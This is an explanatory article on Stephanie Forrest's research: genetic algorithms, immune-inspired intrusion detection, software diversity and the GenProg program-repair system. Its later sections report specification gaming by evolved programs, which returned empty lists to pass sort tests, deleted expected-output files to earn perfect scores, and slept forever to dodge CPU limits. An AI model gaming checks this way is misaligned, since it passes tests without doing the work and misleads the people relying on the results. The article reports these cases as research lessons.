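# Stephanie Forrest on robust adaptive systems and surprising evolved behavior

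## Forrest's career and the genetic algorithm

Stephanie Forrest is a computer scientist at Arizona State University who studies what computing can borrow from biology. She and her collaborators have built GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, and intrusion detectors modeled on the immune system. She also argues that software is becoming more like biology. Much of this work uses the genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection and that her doctoral advisor, John Holland, invented.

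Forrest met Holland more or less by accident. In 1979, with a liberal arts degree from St. John's College, she walked into a department at the University of Michigan looking for a programming course, and somebody sent her down the hall to him. She recalled in his Communications of the ACM obituary that they talked about Gödel, gliders and "some weird ideas I couldn't parse about combining genetics and computers", and that she left forty-five minutes later with an application form for the doctoral program. Holland became her advisor, as she confirmed in the obituary and in a retrospective on his ideas written with Melanie Mitchell, another of his students (Forrest and Mitchell, 2016). Forrest's 1985 dissertation dealt with classifier systems, Holland's model of how a mind might learn. In a classifier system, a population of if-then rules competes to act, rules that lead to rewards gain strength,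 and a genetic algorithm recombines rules to make new ones.

Forrest spent three years at Teknowledge, a company in Palo Alto, and two as a postdoctoral fellow at Los Alamos National Laboratory. According to the curriculum vitae in Forrest (2022), she was then at the University of New Mexico from 1990 to 2017 and has been at Arizona State since. She has also belonged for decades to the Santa Fe Institute, a research center for complex systems. The institute's profile page, *Stephanie Forrest*, dates her first visits to 1989 and lists her as a senior science advisor on cyber policy at the US State Department in 2013–2014. In 2026 Arizona State made her a Regents Professor, its highest faculty honor, according to ASU News' *From wannabe high school math teacher to Regents Professor*.

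Holland also helped to shape the Santa Fe Institute. In the early 1980s he joined a small group, mostly physicists, who wanted to know what immune systems, ecologies, financial markets, cities and brains have in common. They called these complex adaptive systems, meaning systems of many interacting parts that change in response to one another. Forrest and Mitchell add that the interactions are typically nonlinear, that patterns emerge at several scales of space and time, and that evolution and learning keep adjusting the rules by which the parts behave. They admit that this list falls well short of a formal definition. Holland thought that such a system never settles into a final best state, and that one in stable equilibrium is essentially dead. He wanted the genetic algorithm to put adaptation into a form that a computer could run and a mathematician could analyze, and he saw its later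 success as an engineering tool as a bonus.

### How a genetic algorithm works

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones, and varies the copies by mutation and recombination (crossover). Each candidate is usually a string of bits. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe the simple version as a loop. The program creates a population of random strings and calculates the fitness of each. It then applies selection, crossover and mutation to produce a new population, and repeats from the fitness calculation. Each pass through the loop is called a generation.

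The fitness function does the calculation in the second step. It automatically gives each candidate a score, which determines which candidates the program copies. For example, if the candidates are strings of eight bits and the score is the number of ones, the population might include 11101000, which scores 4, and 00110111, which scores 5.

The program first selects parents. Under fitness-proportionate selection, the second string is slightly more likely than the first to become a parent, in the ratio 5 to 4. If the program picks both, crossover, the usual form of recombination, cuts them at the same random place and swaps the tails. A cut after the third bit produces the offspring 11110111 and 00101000, with scores of 7 and 2. The first child is better than either parent because it combines the good front of one with the good back of the other. Mutation then flips an occasional bit at random.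 If it flips the fifth bit of the better child, the result is 11111111, the best possible string. This is unlikely because mutation rates are low. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, gives one flip per thousand bits as a typical rate, and 50 to 500 or more generations as a typical run.

The fitness function is the only part of the loop that represents the problem. In one of Mitchell's examples, a robot must get from the entrance of a room to the exit in at most 100 moves. Two bits encode each move (forward, backward, left or right), so a candidate is a string of 200 bits, and its fitness depends on how near the robot is to the exit when the moves run out. If we extend the example and suppose that the program measures this distance in a straight line, a sequence that leaves the robot in a dead end, with only a wall between it and the exit, gets a high score even though the robot is stuck.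 Scoring well on the stated measure while failing at what its author wanted is called specification gaming.

### The royal road functions

By the early 1990s people were using genetic algorithms for circuit layout, job scheduling, weather prediction and much else, without a good account of when they should work. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, called it a "folk theorem" of the field that genetic algorithms beat hill climbers on a wide range of hard problems. A hill climber, one of the simplest search methods, starts with one candidate solution, changes it slightly, and keeps changes that help. The supposed advantage of the genetic algorithm was crossover, which can join partial solutions from different parents.

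Holland had stated this idea more precisely as the building-block hypothesis. It uses schemas, which are templates in which some bits are fixed and the others, marked with asterisks, can take either value. The schema `11******` covers every eight-bit string that begins with two ones. A schema's order is the number of its fixed bits. The hypothesis is that a genetic algorithm works well when short, low-order schemas raise fitness by themselves and crossover can combine strings that contain them into strings with larger schemas of even higher fitness. Because each string is an instance of many schemas, scoring a modest population should sample a far larger number of building blocks. Holland called this implicit parallelism.

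Mitchell, Forrest and Holland tested the idea on fitness functions whose building blocks they had chosen in advance, so that crossover would have what they called a royal road to the best string. The first function gave credit for blocks of eight ones in a 64-bit string, extra credit for adjacent pairs of blocks, more for groups of four, and most for the whole string. At first the results were as they hoped. Over 50 runs the genetic algorithm needed 590 generations on average with crossover and 1,022 without it, and their hill climber never found the optimum.

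Then they took out the intermediate rewards, expecting the search to slow down for want of stepping stones. It sped up, to 427 generations.

The function called R1 is simpler again. It divides a string of 64 bits into eight blocks of eight and gives 8 points for each block that consists entirely of ones:

R1(x) = 8 × (number of complete blocks in x)

The best string, all ones, scores 64. An incomplete block earns no credit, so a string with seven ones in every block scores zero even though 56 of its 64 bits are right. About 97% of random strings also score zero. This seems hard for a hill climber, which changes one bit at a time, because most changes will leave the score the same. A genetic algorithm, however, ought to find different blocks in different strings and combine them.

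In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest compared a genetic algorithm with three hill climbers, running each method 200 times. They counted calls to the fitness function, because these take up nearly all the computing time in practical applications. The genetic algorithm found the optimum after an average of 61,334 evaluations. Two of the hill climbers never found it within the limit of 256,000. The third, random-mutation hill climbing, needed 6,179, about a tenth as many as the genetic algorithm.

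The winning method, random-mutation hill climbing, flips one randomly chosen bit and keeps the new string if its score is equal or higher. Accepting equal scores gives it the advantage. Mitchell and Forrest explain in *Fitness Landscapes* that the two losing methods move only when a flip improves the score, which on R1 requires a block that already has seven ones. If no flip does, they restart from a new random string. Random-mutation hill climbing can keep changing bits that don't affect the score until a block happens to fill with ones. It then keeps that block, because any flip that broke it would lower the score.

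The same rule makes the running time easy to estimate. A single block of eight takes 301.2 evaluations on average. Once one block is complete, an eighth of all flips land inside it and go to waste, so the next block takes 8/7 as long; by the last block seven flips in eight are wasted, and it takes eight times as long. For N blocks of K ones, with E the time for one block alone, the total comes to

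E × N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

where E is a little more than 2 to the power K. For R1 this gives 6,549, reasonably close to the 6,179 that Mitchell and colleagues measured. So the hill climber's result needs no special explanation. The puzzle is why the genetic algorithm was so slow.

Their answer was hitchhiking. Suppose one string in the population acquires a second complete block. It now scores 16 while its rivals score 8 or nothing, so selection copies it heavily. Because selection copies whole strings, any zeros in the other six blocks spread along with the two complete blocks. Within a few generations, most of the population may descend from that string and share its zeros, and a useful block that another string had found can disappear. Positions close to the complete blocks are affected most, since a random cut is less likely to separate neighbors. The members of the population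 become near copies of one another, so evaluating them yields little of the new information about unfinished blocks that implicit parallelism depends on.

The earlier experiment gives more direct evidence of hitchhiking, which also explains the odd result with the stepping stones: the extra reward for intermediate progress made hitchhiking worse. In that experiment, a string with two adjacent blocks scored 32, while a string with one scored 8. Mitchell and colleagues plotted how common each schema was over time. In a typical run, the double block quickly became more common while one or more of the separate blocks elsewhere in the string declined, sometimes to nothing.

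Could any genetic algorithm do better on R1? To find out how much better, the 1993 study analyzed an idealized version that nobody could use in practice, because it knows beforehand which blocks count. It draws a completely fresh random string at every step. When the string contains a block not seen before, the procedure splices that block at once into a saved string. The expected time is about

2ᴷ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

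which for R1 is roughly 700 evaluations. That is faster than the hill climber by a factor of about N, the number of blocks, because a fresh string tests all the blocks together and a one-bit flip tests only one of them. Mitchell and colleagues treat the figure as a lower bound for a real genetic algorithm. The one they had actually run took nearly ninety times as long.

The gap between the two suggested what a real genetic algorithm would need to win. The population must be large enough, selection slow enough and mutation frequent enough that no position becomes stuck at one value in most of the strings. Selection must still be strong enough to keep good blocks. Crossover must combine two blocks in much less time than it takes to discover one. The string must also be long, because the advantage grows with the number of blocks. Some of these requirements conflict (frequent mutation, for example,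 breaks up finished blocks), and the theory did not supply the settings that would balance them.

A first attempt at that balance, a function called R3, separated the eight blocks with stretches of 24 bits that had no effect on the score. It also raised the score by only a small fixed step when a string reached a new level, so that no string could take over quickly. In preliminary runs with a population of 2,000, hitchhiking fell significantly. The next function, R4, kept the small steps but dropped the spacers and doubled the problem to 128 bits and sixteen blocks. Its four levels were one block, an adjacent pair, a group of four, and a group of eight. Over 37 runs, the genetic algorithm and random-mutation hill climbing took about the same time to reach the first level, but the genetic algorithm reached the second and third much faster, and it reached the third about twice as often. Neither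 reached the fourth within a million evaluations. The researchers called these results preliminary, and they show a modest advantage for the genetic algorithm on a function revised with its known weakness in mind.

R1 is also a rather special case that favors the hill climber. Changing a zero to a one never lowers the score, so every string has a path to the optimum with no downward step, and a method that accepts equal scores cannot get trapped. Many other problems do have valleys. In 1992 the same three researchers had sketched landscapes in which a belt of low fitness surrounds the best region, and conjectured that crossover would jump the belt while a hill climber would be slow to cross it. The R1 result is not evidence for or against that conjecture, and Mitchell and Forrest never offered R1 as a realistic problem. They concluded only that the building-block hypothesis is not enough,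 by itself, to identify the problems that suit a genetic algorithm.

The mistake is still striking, because the function scored strings of only 64 bits, its designers had chosen every building block themselves, and one of them had invented the genetic algorithm. The string with the highest score was the one they wanted, so specification gaming was not the cause. They had misjudged how an evolving population would reach that string.

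## Intrusion detection and software diversity modelled on immunity

In the early 1990s, most antivirus programs searched for the signatures of known viruses, so they missed new ones. The immune system can recognize microbes it has never encountered, and Forrest wanted computers to have a similar ability. Immunologists call the underlying task self/nonself discrimination, which means distinguishing a system's own normal patterns from foreign ones.

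The body's solution relies partly on T cells, a kind of white blood cell. A partly random genetic process makes their receptors, so some new cells react to the body's own proteins. The thymus, a small organ in the chest, destroys those cells and releases the rest. Forrest, Perelson and colleagues turned this process into an algorithm called negative selection in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994). The algorithm makes detectors at random and discards any that match normal patterns, so the remaining detectors match only abnormal patterns. Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, calls their work the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer.

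### Negative selection

The algorithm cuts the data it protects, known as self, into segments of equal length. It then generates random strings of that length, discards any that match a segment, and keeps the rest as detectors. From then on it repeatedly compares the detectors with the data. No detector matched the original data, so a match means the data has changed.

Exact matches between long strings are too rare to be useful, so Forrest and colleagues count two strings as matching if they agree in at least r contiguous positions. In one of their examples, the data consist of the segments 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, and r is 2. The algorithm rejects the random string 1000 because it agrees with 0000 in the last three positions. It keeps 1101 as a detector because it does not agree with any of the four segments in two neighboring positions. If a virus later changes the last segment to 0001,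 the detector agrees with it in the last two positions and the algorithm reports a change. The same detector would miss a change in the third segment from 0011 to 0010.

How many detectors are enough? For strings of l symbols from an alphabet of m symbols, the probability that two random strings match is approximately

P ≈ m⁻ʳ × [(l − r)(m − 1)/m + 1]

With 32-bit strings and r = 8, this gives 13/256, or 0.0508. The exact value is 0.0502, so about one random pair in twenty matches. The probability that N detectors all miss a random change is (1 − P)ᴺ. To keep that probability down to F, the algorithm needs about

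N ≈ −ln F / P

detectors. For a 10% chance of missing a change, this is 2.303/0.0502, which rounds up to 46.

The amount of data does not appear in this formula, so in theory 46 detectors can protect a file of any size. The difficulty is in making them. A random string becomes a detector only if it avoids matching every segment of self, and with S segments the probability of that is (1 − P)ˢ. The algorithm must therefore generate about

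N / (1 − P)ˢ

random strings to end up with N detectors. For 8 segments that means 69 strings. For 128 segments, which is only 512 bytes of data, it means 33,561, and Forrest and colleagues needed 34,915 on average when they tried it. Every 13 or 14 additional segments double the number. At a thousand segments, or about four kilobytes, it would be around 10²⁴.

A stricter matching rule reduces the number of random strings that must be generated, because fewer of them match self. This number is lowest when P is about 1/S. Forrest and colleagues tested the effect on a small DOS program of 655 segments, which they infected with a simple virus called Timid. With r = 9, they had to generate about 7,300 strings to get ten detectors, which caught the virus in all 100 trials. With r = 10, they needed only 382 strings, but the detectors missed the virus twice. The formula predicts roughly a hundred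 million strings for r = 9, far more than they needed. They attribute the difference to the formula's assumption that the protected strings are random, which real programs are not.

By contrast, the formula underestimated the share of changes that detectors would miss. With 128 random segments, it predicted that 46 detectors would miss 9.4% of changes, but they missed 15.7%, probably because the strings that survive selection are no longer a random sample.

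The method is most useful when many computers use it. Each makes its own random detectors, so one computer may detect a change that another misses. Ten computers with about five detectors each are together as reliable as one computer with 46. But any one of the ten is easier to attack, a tradeoff Forrest and colleagues accepted. The method also needs data that rarely change, and it does not detect deletions.

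### System calls as a sense of self

People update their software, edit files and install new programs all the time, so a definition of self based on stored files soon goes out of date. Stored code also does no harm until it runs. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues therefore looked for self in the behavior of running programs. They recorded system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. They concentrated on programs with administrator privileges, which can do the most damage and tend to repeat a few tasks. To keep the method simple, they recorded only the order of the calls and ignored the details of each request.

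Suppose a program normally makes the calls open, read, write, read, write, close. With a window of three calls, the method notes which calls can come one and two places after each call:

| Call | One place later | Two places later |
|---|---|---|
| open | read | write |
| read | write | read, close |
| write | read, close | write |
| close | none | none |

Now the program runs again and makes the calls open, read, write, open, write, close. Only the fourth call has changed, but it belongs to four pairs, and none of them is in the table. For example, the table includes write two places after open, but not immediately after it. The trace contains nine pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4/9, or 44%.

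The main test used sendmail, a Unix mail program. Forrest and colleagues sent it 112 messages designed to cover its normal uses, and recorded over 1.5 million system calls. The calls varied much less than the researchers expected. With a window of six, the database held only about 1,500 pairs, and almost no new ones appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Other programs were easy to tell apart from sendmail, with mismatch rates of about 5% to 32% against its database.

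They then ran several attacks, most of them on sendmail and one on the printing program lpr. They also tried a harmless fault, in which two mail accounts forward messages to each other forever. These were the percentages of mismatches:

| Event | Window of 5 | Window of 6 | Window of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail appended to a protected file | 3.8 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Overlong log message (four runs) | 1.4–4.1 | 1.5–4.2 | 1.7–5.3 |
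| Misuse of an old mail alias | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| File overwritten through the print queue (lpr) | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Failed break-in, first script | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Failed break-in, second script | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Forwarding loop | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

Every event produced a nonzero rate, but the rate is a poor guide to an event's severity. The forwarding loop had a higher rate than two of the successful attacks. Normal sendmail had a rate of zero, but this means little because the database already included all the normal test messages.

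In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) tested window lengths from 2 to 30 calls. The shortest windows missed the attack through the mail alias. Increasing the length beyond about six calls made little difference, and they chose ten to leave a margin for error. These results come from a handful of attacks, and a different attack might need a longer window.

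The same study measured false alarms in ordinary use. The researchers recorded 2,766 print jobs on 77 computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) over two weeks. This time they stored whole sequences of calls and measured how far each new sequence was from the nearest normal one. After learning from 700 jobs, the detector raised about one false alarm per hundred jobs, or two a day. Learning from twice as many jobs halved the rate. However, the researchers had set the threshold to catch the one lpr attack they had, so the result does not show how many other attacks the detector would miss.

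Hofmeyr and colleagues also examined the causes of the false alarms. One came from a print job so large that the computer ran out of disk space, and another from a missing file that lpr needed to reach the printer. An administrator would want to know about both problems. Other false alarms came from legitimate but unusual uses, such as printing through a link to another file.

An update or a new configuration can change a program's normal behavior, and then the detector has to learn again. If an attack happens while it is learning, the detector may learn to treat the attack as normal. Some researchers avoided this risk by working out the permitted calls from the program's code. In their review of the field, *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008) agree that this method eliminates false alarms. But they object that many attacks use parts of a program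 that hardly ever run, and a detector based on the code would accept them. They suggest that the two methods can complement each other.

A more basic objection is that an informed attacker can imitate a program's normal behavior. Forrest and colleagues reply that normal behavior differs from site to site. MIT and the University of New Mexico used the same printing program on the same operating system, yet only 29% of the sequences in MIT's database also appeared in New Mexico's. An imitation that works at one site may therefore fail at the other. They admit that nobody had thoroughly tested how much protection this gives, and that an attacker who can corrupt a program's memory can probably evade any system-call monitor used as the only defense.

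### Slowing down suspicious programs

A detector that alerts an administrator several times a day is a burden, and one that shuts down programs automatically will sometimes shut down the wrong one. In *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, Somayaji and Forrest (2000) tried a response in between. Their system, pH (for "process homeostasis"), was a modification of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It monitored every running program and slowed down those that behaved strangely.

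pH counts how many of a program's last 128 system calls were anomalous. If the count, A, is above zero, it delays each further call by a time proportional to 2ᴬ. At the setting that Somayaji and Forrest used, the delay was 4 × 2ᴬ hundredths of a second. One anomaly costs 0.08 seconds per call, which a user may not notice. Ten cost 41 seconds per call, and twenty cost more than eleven hours. Long before that, most network connections will time out. An isolated false alarm therefore does little harm, while a cluster of anomalies, which is what attacks usually produce, effectively stops the program.

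They tested pH on three attacks. Two were on SSH, a program for logging in to a computer remotely, and produced only four or five anomalies each. The delays slowed the attackers but did not keep them out. pH could also block suspicious programs from starting other programs, and this stopped both attacks. The third attack used sendmail to exploit a flaw in Linux itself. Blocking had no effect on it, but one process produced 47 anomalies, and the resulting delays of at least two hours stopped the attack.

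The monitoring added about 4.7 microseconds to each system call, several times what a simple call normally takes. Most programs spend little time on such calls, so they slowed only modestly overall. Compiling the Linux kernel took about 4% longer and searching the file system about 10% longer, while the video game Quake 2 ran as fast as before.

False alarms were a greater nuisance when Somayaji and Forrest installed pH on their own computers. Small programs such as a desktop clock made so many repetitive calls that pH soon treated its record of their normal behavior as complete, then slowed them down when the user moved a window. pH could also slow the program that controls the screen, which could freeze the user's whole session. Somayaji and Forrest concluded that pH needed better rules for when to treat a record as complete, and they noted that someone could deliberately trigger the delays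 to disable a program.

### Diversity between copies of a program

Differences between sites had happened to help the system-call detector, and Forrest and her colleagues also wanted to create such differences deliberately. Software diversity means varying the copies of a program so that one attack does not work on all of them. *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) compared the computers of the time to a species with little genetic variation, in which one disease can spread to almost every member. Manufacturers sold huge numbers of identical copies because these were cheaper to make and easier to maintain. An attacker who found a way into one could use the same script on thousands or millions of others.

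Forrest and colleagues proposed randomizing whatever a program's users and programmers do not rely on. A programming language specifies what a program must compute, but usually not where the program keeps its data in memory or how the machine code is arranged. Compilers still tend to make the same choices every time, and attackers come to depend on those choices. The researchers listed many features that a system could vary, including instruction order, memory layout and the names of system files.

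Forrest and colleagues tried one of these ideas against the buffer overflow, an attack in which input too long for its allotted space overwrites neighboring memory. The attack depends on the distance between the input and the data it is meant to overwrite. They modified a widely used compiler, gcc, to add a random 8 to 64 bytes of padding whenever a program reserved more than 16 bytes on its stack, the memory that holds temporary data. This disrupted an existing attack on lpr. Two test programs ran at practically the same speed as before, and they estimated that the method needed 10% to 15% more stack space. They tested only one attack, though, and with eight possible amounts of padding an attacker would sometimes guess correctly.

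Security experts tend to distrust methods that depend on hiding how a system works. Forrest and colleagues answered that passwords and encryption keys are secrets too, and that randomization automatically gives each computer new secrets, which a correct program never needs. They acknowledged that randomization doesn't address flaws in what a program is designed to do, and that it can break legitimate programs that rely on an accidental feature.

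The major operating systems now use a related method called address-space layout randomization, which puts a program's stack, libraries and other parts at unpredictable places in memory when the program loads. The 1997 proposal included random memory layouts, and Forrest and her coauthors expected that changing a program at load time would take fewer resources than changing it at compile time.

*Randomized Instruction Set Emulation to Disrupt Binary Code Injection Attacks* (Barrantes, Ackley and colleagues, 2003), which Forrest co-authored, proposed a more radical version, in which every running program has its own private, randomized instruction set. The system scrambles the program's instructions as it loads them and unscrambles each one just before it runs. Instructions inserted by an attacker were never scrambled, so unscrambling turns them into nonsense, however the attacker got them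 in. The prototype, described again in *Randomized Instruction Set Emulation* (Barrantes, Ackley and colleagues, 2005), used Valgrind, software that translates a program's machine code while it runs. The method does not protect against attacks that misuse instructions already in the program, and unlike address randomization it has not become standard.

Both kinds of randomization weaken if the attacker learns the secret. In *N-Variant Systems*, other researchers proposed a design that needs no secrets. It runs several variants of a program side by side on the same input. The variants are built so that an attack of a given type cannot succeed against all of them, and if an attack takes over one, the difference in their behavior reveals the attack.

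In 2022, Forrest, Espinoza, Wood and Tiwari applied a similar idea to microservices in a study that Forrest lists in *CyberBio* as *Back to the Future: N-Versioning of Microservices*. A microservice is a small program that does one job within a larger application and communicates with the rest over a network. N-versioning means running several versions of the same program and comparing their outputs. It suits microservices because each has a narrow, well-defined interface, so an operator can run several versions of one vulnerable service without changing the rest of the application. However, each additional version needs more computing resources, and programmers who work separately often make the same mistakes, in which case the versions produce the same wrong output.

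### Living with imperfect security

None of these defenses keeps out every attack, and Forrest did not expect them to. She and her co-authors argued in 1998 that security policies, programs and configurations all have flaws in practice, so people must accept imperfect security. They were more willing to tolerate missed attacks than false alarms, because additional layers can catch what the first one misses. If three independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, only one in a thousand gets past all three, but each layer adds its own false alarms. *Principles of a Computer Immune System* (Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 1997) lists "imperfect detection" among the desirable features of an immune system, along with diversity and self-repair.

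In a talk at a Phoenix restaurant, covered in ASU Now's *Cybersecurity expert speaks out on digital threats, bio-inspired solutions*, Forrest told a general audience that most cybersecurity is "whack-a-mole", a series of reactions to attacks that have already happened, which leaves millions of machines vulnerable. She called biology "the true science of security" because living things have always had adversaries and have had to evolve defenses against them. In 2023 she and 21 co-authors, including Perelson, published *Challenges in Cybersecurity: Lessons from Biological Defense Systems*.

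In the 2008 review, Forrest and colleagues wrote that diversity had become widely accepted, while adaptable defenses and graduated responses like pH's delays remained controversial. They also wrote that the field had largely ignored their case for generic defenses and for computers that protect themselves without human help.

The biological comparison also fits a large population of computers better than it fits a single computer. A species can survive an epidemic that kills some of its members, but a hospital whose patient records have been stolen benefits little if the same attack failed at another hospital.

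## GenProg: evolving bug fixes, and how they exploited weak tests

Slowing down an attack doesn't fix the flaw that made it possible. In 2009 Forrest, Westley Weimer, Claire Le Goues and ThanhVu Nguyen introduced GenProg, which tries to fix bugs without a programmer. It uses genetic programming, a genetic algorithm whose candidates are programs, to evolve variants of a faulty program until one passes all its tests. Researchers call this automated program repair. Two of the group's 2009 papers won awards ten years later for their influence, according to Forrest's *Publications on Software Engineering*.

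### How GenProg works

GenProg needs the program's C source code and a test suite. The program must fail at least one test that demonstrates the bug. The tests it passes represent the behavior a repair should preserve. GenProg has no other information about what the program is meant to do.

There are endless ways to change a program, so GenProg narrows the search. It edits whole statements, such as an assignment or a loop, and concentrates on those that run during the failing test but not during the passing ones. It inserts only statements copied from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a programmer who forgot a check in one place probably remembered it in another.

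Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues (2009), in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*, illustrate the method with a short program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b. In outline:

```
if a is 0:
    print b
while b is not 0:
    if a > b: subtract b from a
    otherwise: subtract a from b
print a
exit
```

Given 0 and 55, the program correctly prints 55, but then it subtracts 0 from 55 forever. The failing test therefore runs the program on 0 and 55 and passes only if it prints 55 and stops. A second test, which the program already passes, checks that it prints 21 for 1071 and 1029.

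GenProg first records which statements run in each test. "print b" is the only statement that runs in the failing test but not the passing one, so it gets a weight of 1. Statements that run in both tests get a low weight, typically 0.01, and statements that do not run in the failing test get 0. GenProg is more likely to change statements with higher weights. It then creates a population of variants, usually 40. Mutation deletes a statement, inserts a copy of another statement after it, or swaps the two, with equal probability. Crossover swaps the tails of two variants' lists of weighted statements.

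GenProg compiles each variant and runs the tests. A variant that does not compile scores zero. For the others, the fitness function is

(passing tests it still passes) + 10 × (failing tests it now passes)

With the two tests above, the original program scores 1. A variant that consists only of "print b" and "exit" scores 10, because it handles 0 and 55 correctly but wrongly prints 1029 on the other test. A real repair passes both tests and scores 11, so only the second test ranks it above the useless variant.

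In the example, the search copies "exit" from the end of the program and inserts it after "print b", together with a stray subtraction that never runs. This variant passes both tests. GenProg then trims the patch by dropping edits until every remaining one is necessary to pass the tests. This removes the subtraction and leaves only the added "exit", which is a correct fix.

In *GenProg*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) ran the system 100 times on each of 16 programs, using one failing test and a handful of passing ones per program. On average, 77% of the runs found a repair, though the rate ranged from 7% to 100% across programs. A successful search took about six minutes, and the trimmed patches averaged five lines.

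### Repairing 105 bugs

In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues wanted a larger and less selective trial. They searched the histories of eight open-source programs for revisions that made the program pass tests it had previously failed. This gave them 105 bugs in programs totaling 5.1 million lines of code, with 10,193 tests.

Programs of this size required changes to GenProg. A population of complete programs often did not fit in memory, so the new version stored each candidate as a short list of edits. It replaced the swap, which rarely produced a repair, with an operation that overwrites one statement with another. To save time, it scored each candidate on the failing tests and a random tenth of the passing ones, and ran the full test suite only on those that scored best. On the older benchmark programs, the new version found repairs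 68% more often.

The researchers ran ten searches in parallel for each bug on rented Amazon computers, with a limit of 12 hours. GenProg repaired 55 of the 105 bugs, and successful searches took 96 minutes on average. All the attempts cost $403, or $7.32 per repaired bug, not including the time people spend writing the failing test and checking the patch. Of the 55 repairs, 45 were in two programs, the PHP language interpreter and the image library libtiff. GenProg repaired 10 of the 37 bugs in the other six programs.

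The researchers counted a patch as a repair if it passed all the tests. When they let every search run to the end, they collected 318 different patches for the 55 bugs, and they had not inspected them all. They compared two with the human fixes in detail. For a Python bug in the handling of two-digit years, GenProg removed the same 17 lines as the developers but left behind an empty dictionary and an unused flag. Robert O'Callahan, a lead engineer at Mozilla, told them their costs would be "incredibly cheap" if they carried over to his project, but warned that a fix has to be the right one.

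### Repairing a web server after an alarm

GenProg can also start work when an intrusion detector raises an alarm, with no human involved. In an experiment in the *GenProg* paper, a detector learned what normal web requests look like. When it flagged a request as suspicious, the server paused and the request became the failing test. GenProg then searched for a patch, and the server resumed with the patch installed.

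Le Goues and colleagues tried this on two web servers and PHP, all with known security flaws, and replayed a day's real traffic from the University of Virginia. The programs lost less than 8% of the day's requests during the pause, even though the repair ran on the same computer. They then sent 100,000 random requests to each program, and the patched versions failed no more of them than the originals. The patches also stopped ten new variations of each attack, so they did not work only against the original.

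The PHP patch stopped the attack by disabling a feature that replaces single characters in text. The university's room reservation system called the replacement function in 28 places, but losing the feature did not strongly affect its service. Eleven of those calls still worked because they replaced longer strings, and many of the others rarely ran. A different website might have depended on the feature.

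The researchers also gave GenProg three harmless requests as if they were attacks. It found no patch for one. For another, it put a success code in the header of an error page, and for the third, it removed an instruction telling browsers not to store the page. Both changes were minor, but each introduced a fault into a program that had handled the request properly.

One of the servers, nullhttpd, had a flaw in its handling of POST requests, which send data to a server. When the test suite contained no ordinary POST request, GenProg removed the POST feature. After the researchers added one to the tests, GenProg found a repair that kept the feature.

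### Passing the test without doing the job

In his 2013 keynote, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer compared automated repair to a whiny child who gets into the bathtub as told and then points out that nobody mentioned washing. Three of GenProg's worst failures, all cases of specification gaming, later appeared in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such stories by Lehman, Clune and colleagues.

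MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order. An empty list has nothing out of order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. Weimer reports that more tests produced a better repair. A test that the output contained the same items as the input would have ruled out the empty-list repair.

In another experiment, the fitness function compared a program's output with the correct output, which was stored in files, and gave higher scores for smaller differences. After one variant deleted the files, the test found no differences and gave a perfect score to that variant and the rest of the population, although the programs were still broken.

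In the third case, the researchers had limited processor time to stop runaway programs. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would catch these too. Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010), in *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, gave every test eight seconds.

Lehman and colleagues describe the correction for the last two cases only in general terms. They say the researchers changed the fitness function or prohibited certain behavior, and that GenProg eventually produced working programs.

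These stories have little written documentation. For the sorting and sleeping programs, the collection cites Weimer's keynote. In the published abstract, Weimer promises to discuss "lessons learned" if time permits, but he tells neither story, and his slides cover each in a line or two. For the deleted files, the collection cites the assembly-code paper by Schulte and colleagues, which does not mention the incident, though it does say that the researchers ran variants inside a virtual machine because the variants could execute arbitrary code. Weimer's slides include the incident, but not the detail that the other variants also got perfect scores. Schulte, Forrest and Weimer all co-wrote the collection, so the accounts are first-hand, but they are recollections, not documented experiments.

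The slides also describe variants that sent the developers so much email that Amazon suspected them of spamming. In another case, two pieces of test software used different conventions for reporting an error, so a crash counted as a pass, and GenProg made PHP crash every time. Weimer advised anyone who writes tests for a repair system to ask whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes could pass them.

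The organizers of the collection, led by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic, asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes in four categories: badly specified fitness functions, the exploitation of unknown bugs, results better than the experimenters expected, and resemblances to nature. The paper has more than fifty authors because everyone who co-authored a selected submission became one. Its general claims, such as the idea that surprise may be a universal property of complex evolving systems, are therefore not Forrest's alone. Since the organizers picked what they called the "greatest hits", the collection cannot show how often such things happen. They suggest surveying researchers to find out.

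### Overfitting patches

These failures were easy to spot, because a sorting program that returns nothing is obviously broken. An overfitting patch, which passes the given tests but does not fix the program in general, can look much more reasonable. Researchers argued in two 2015 studies that most of GenProg's repairs were of this kind.

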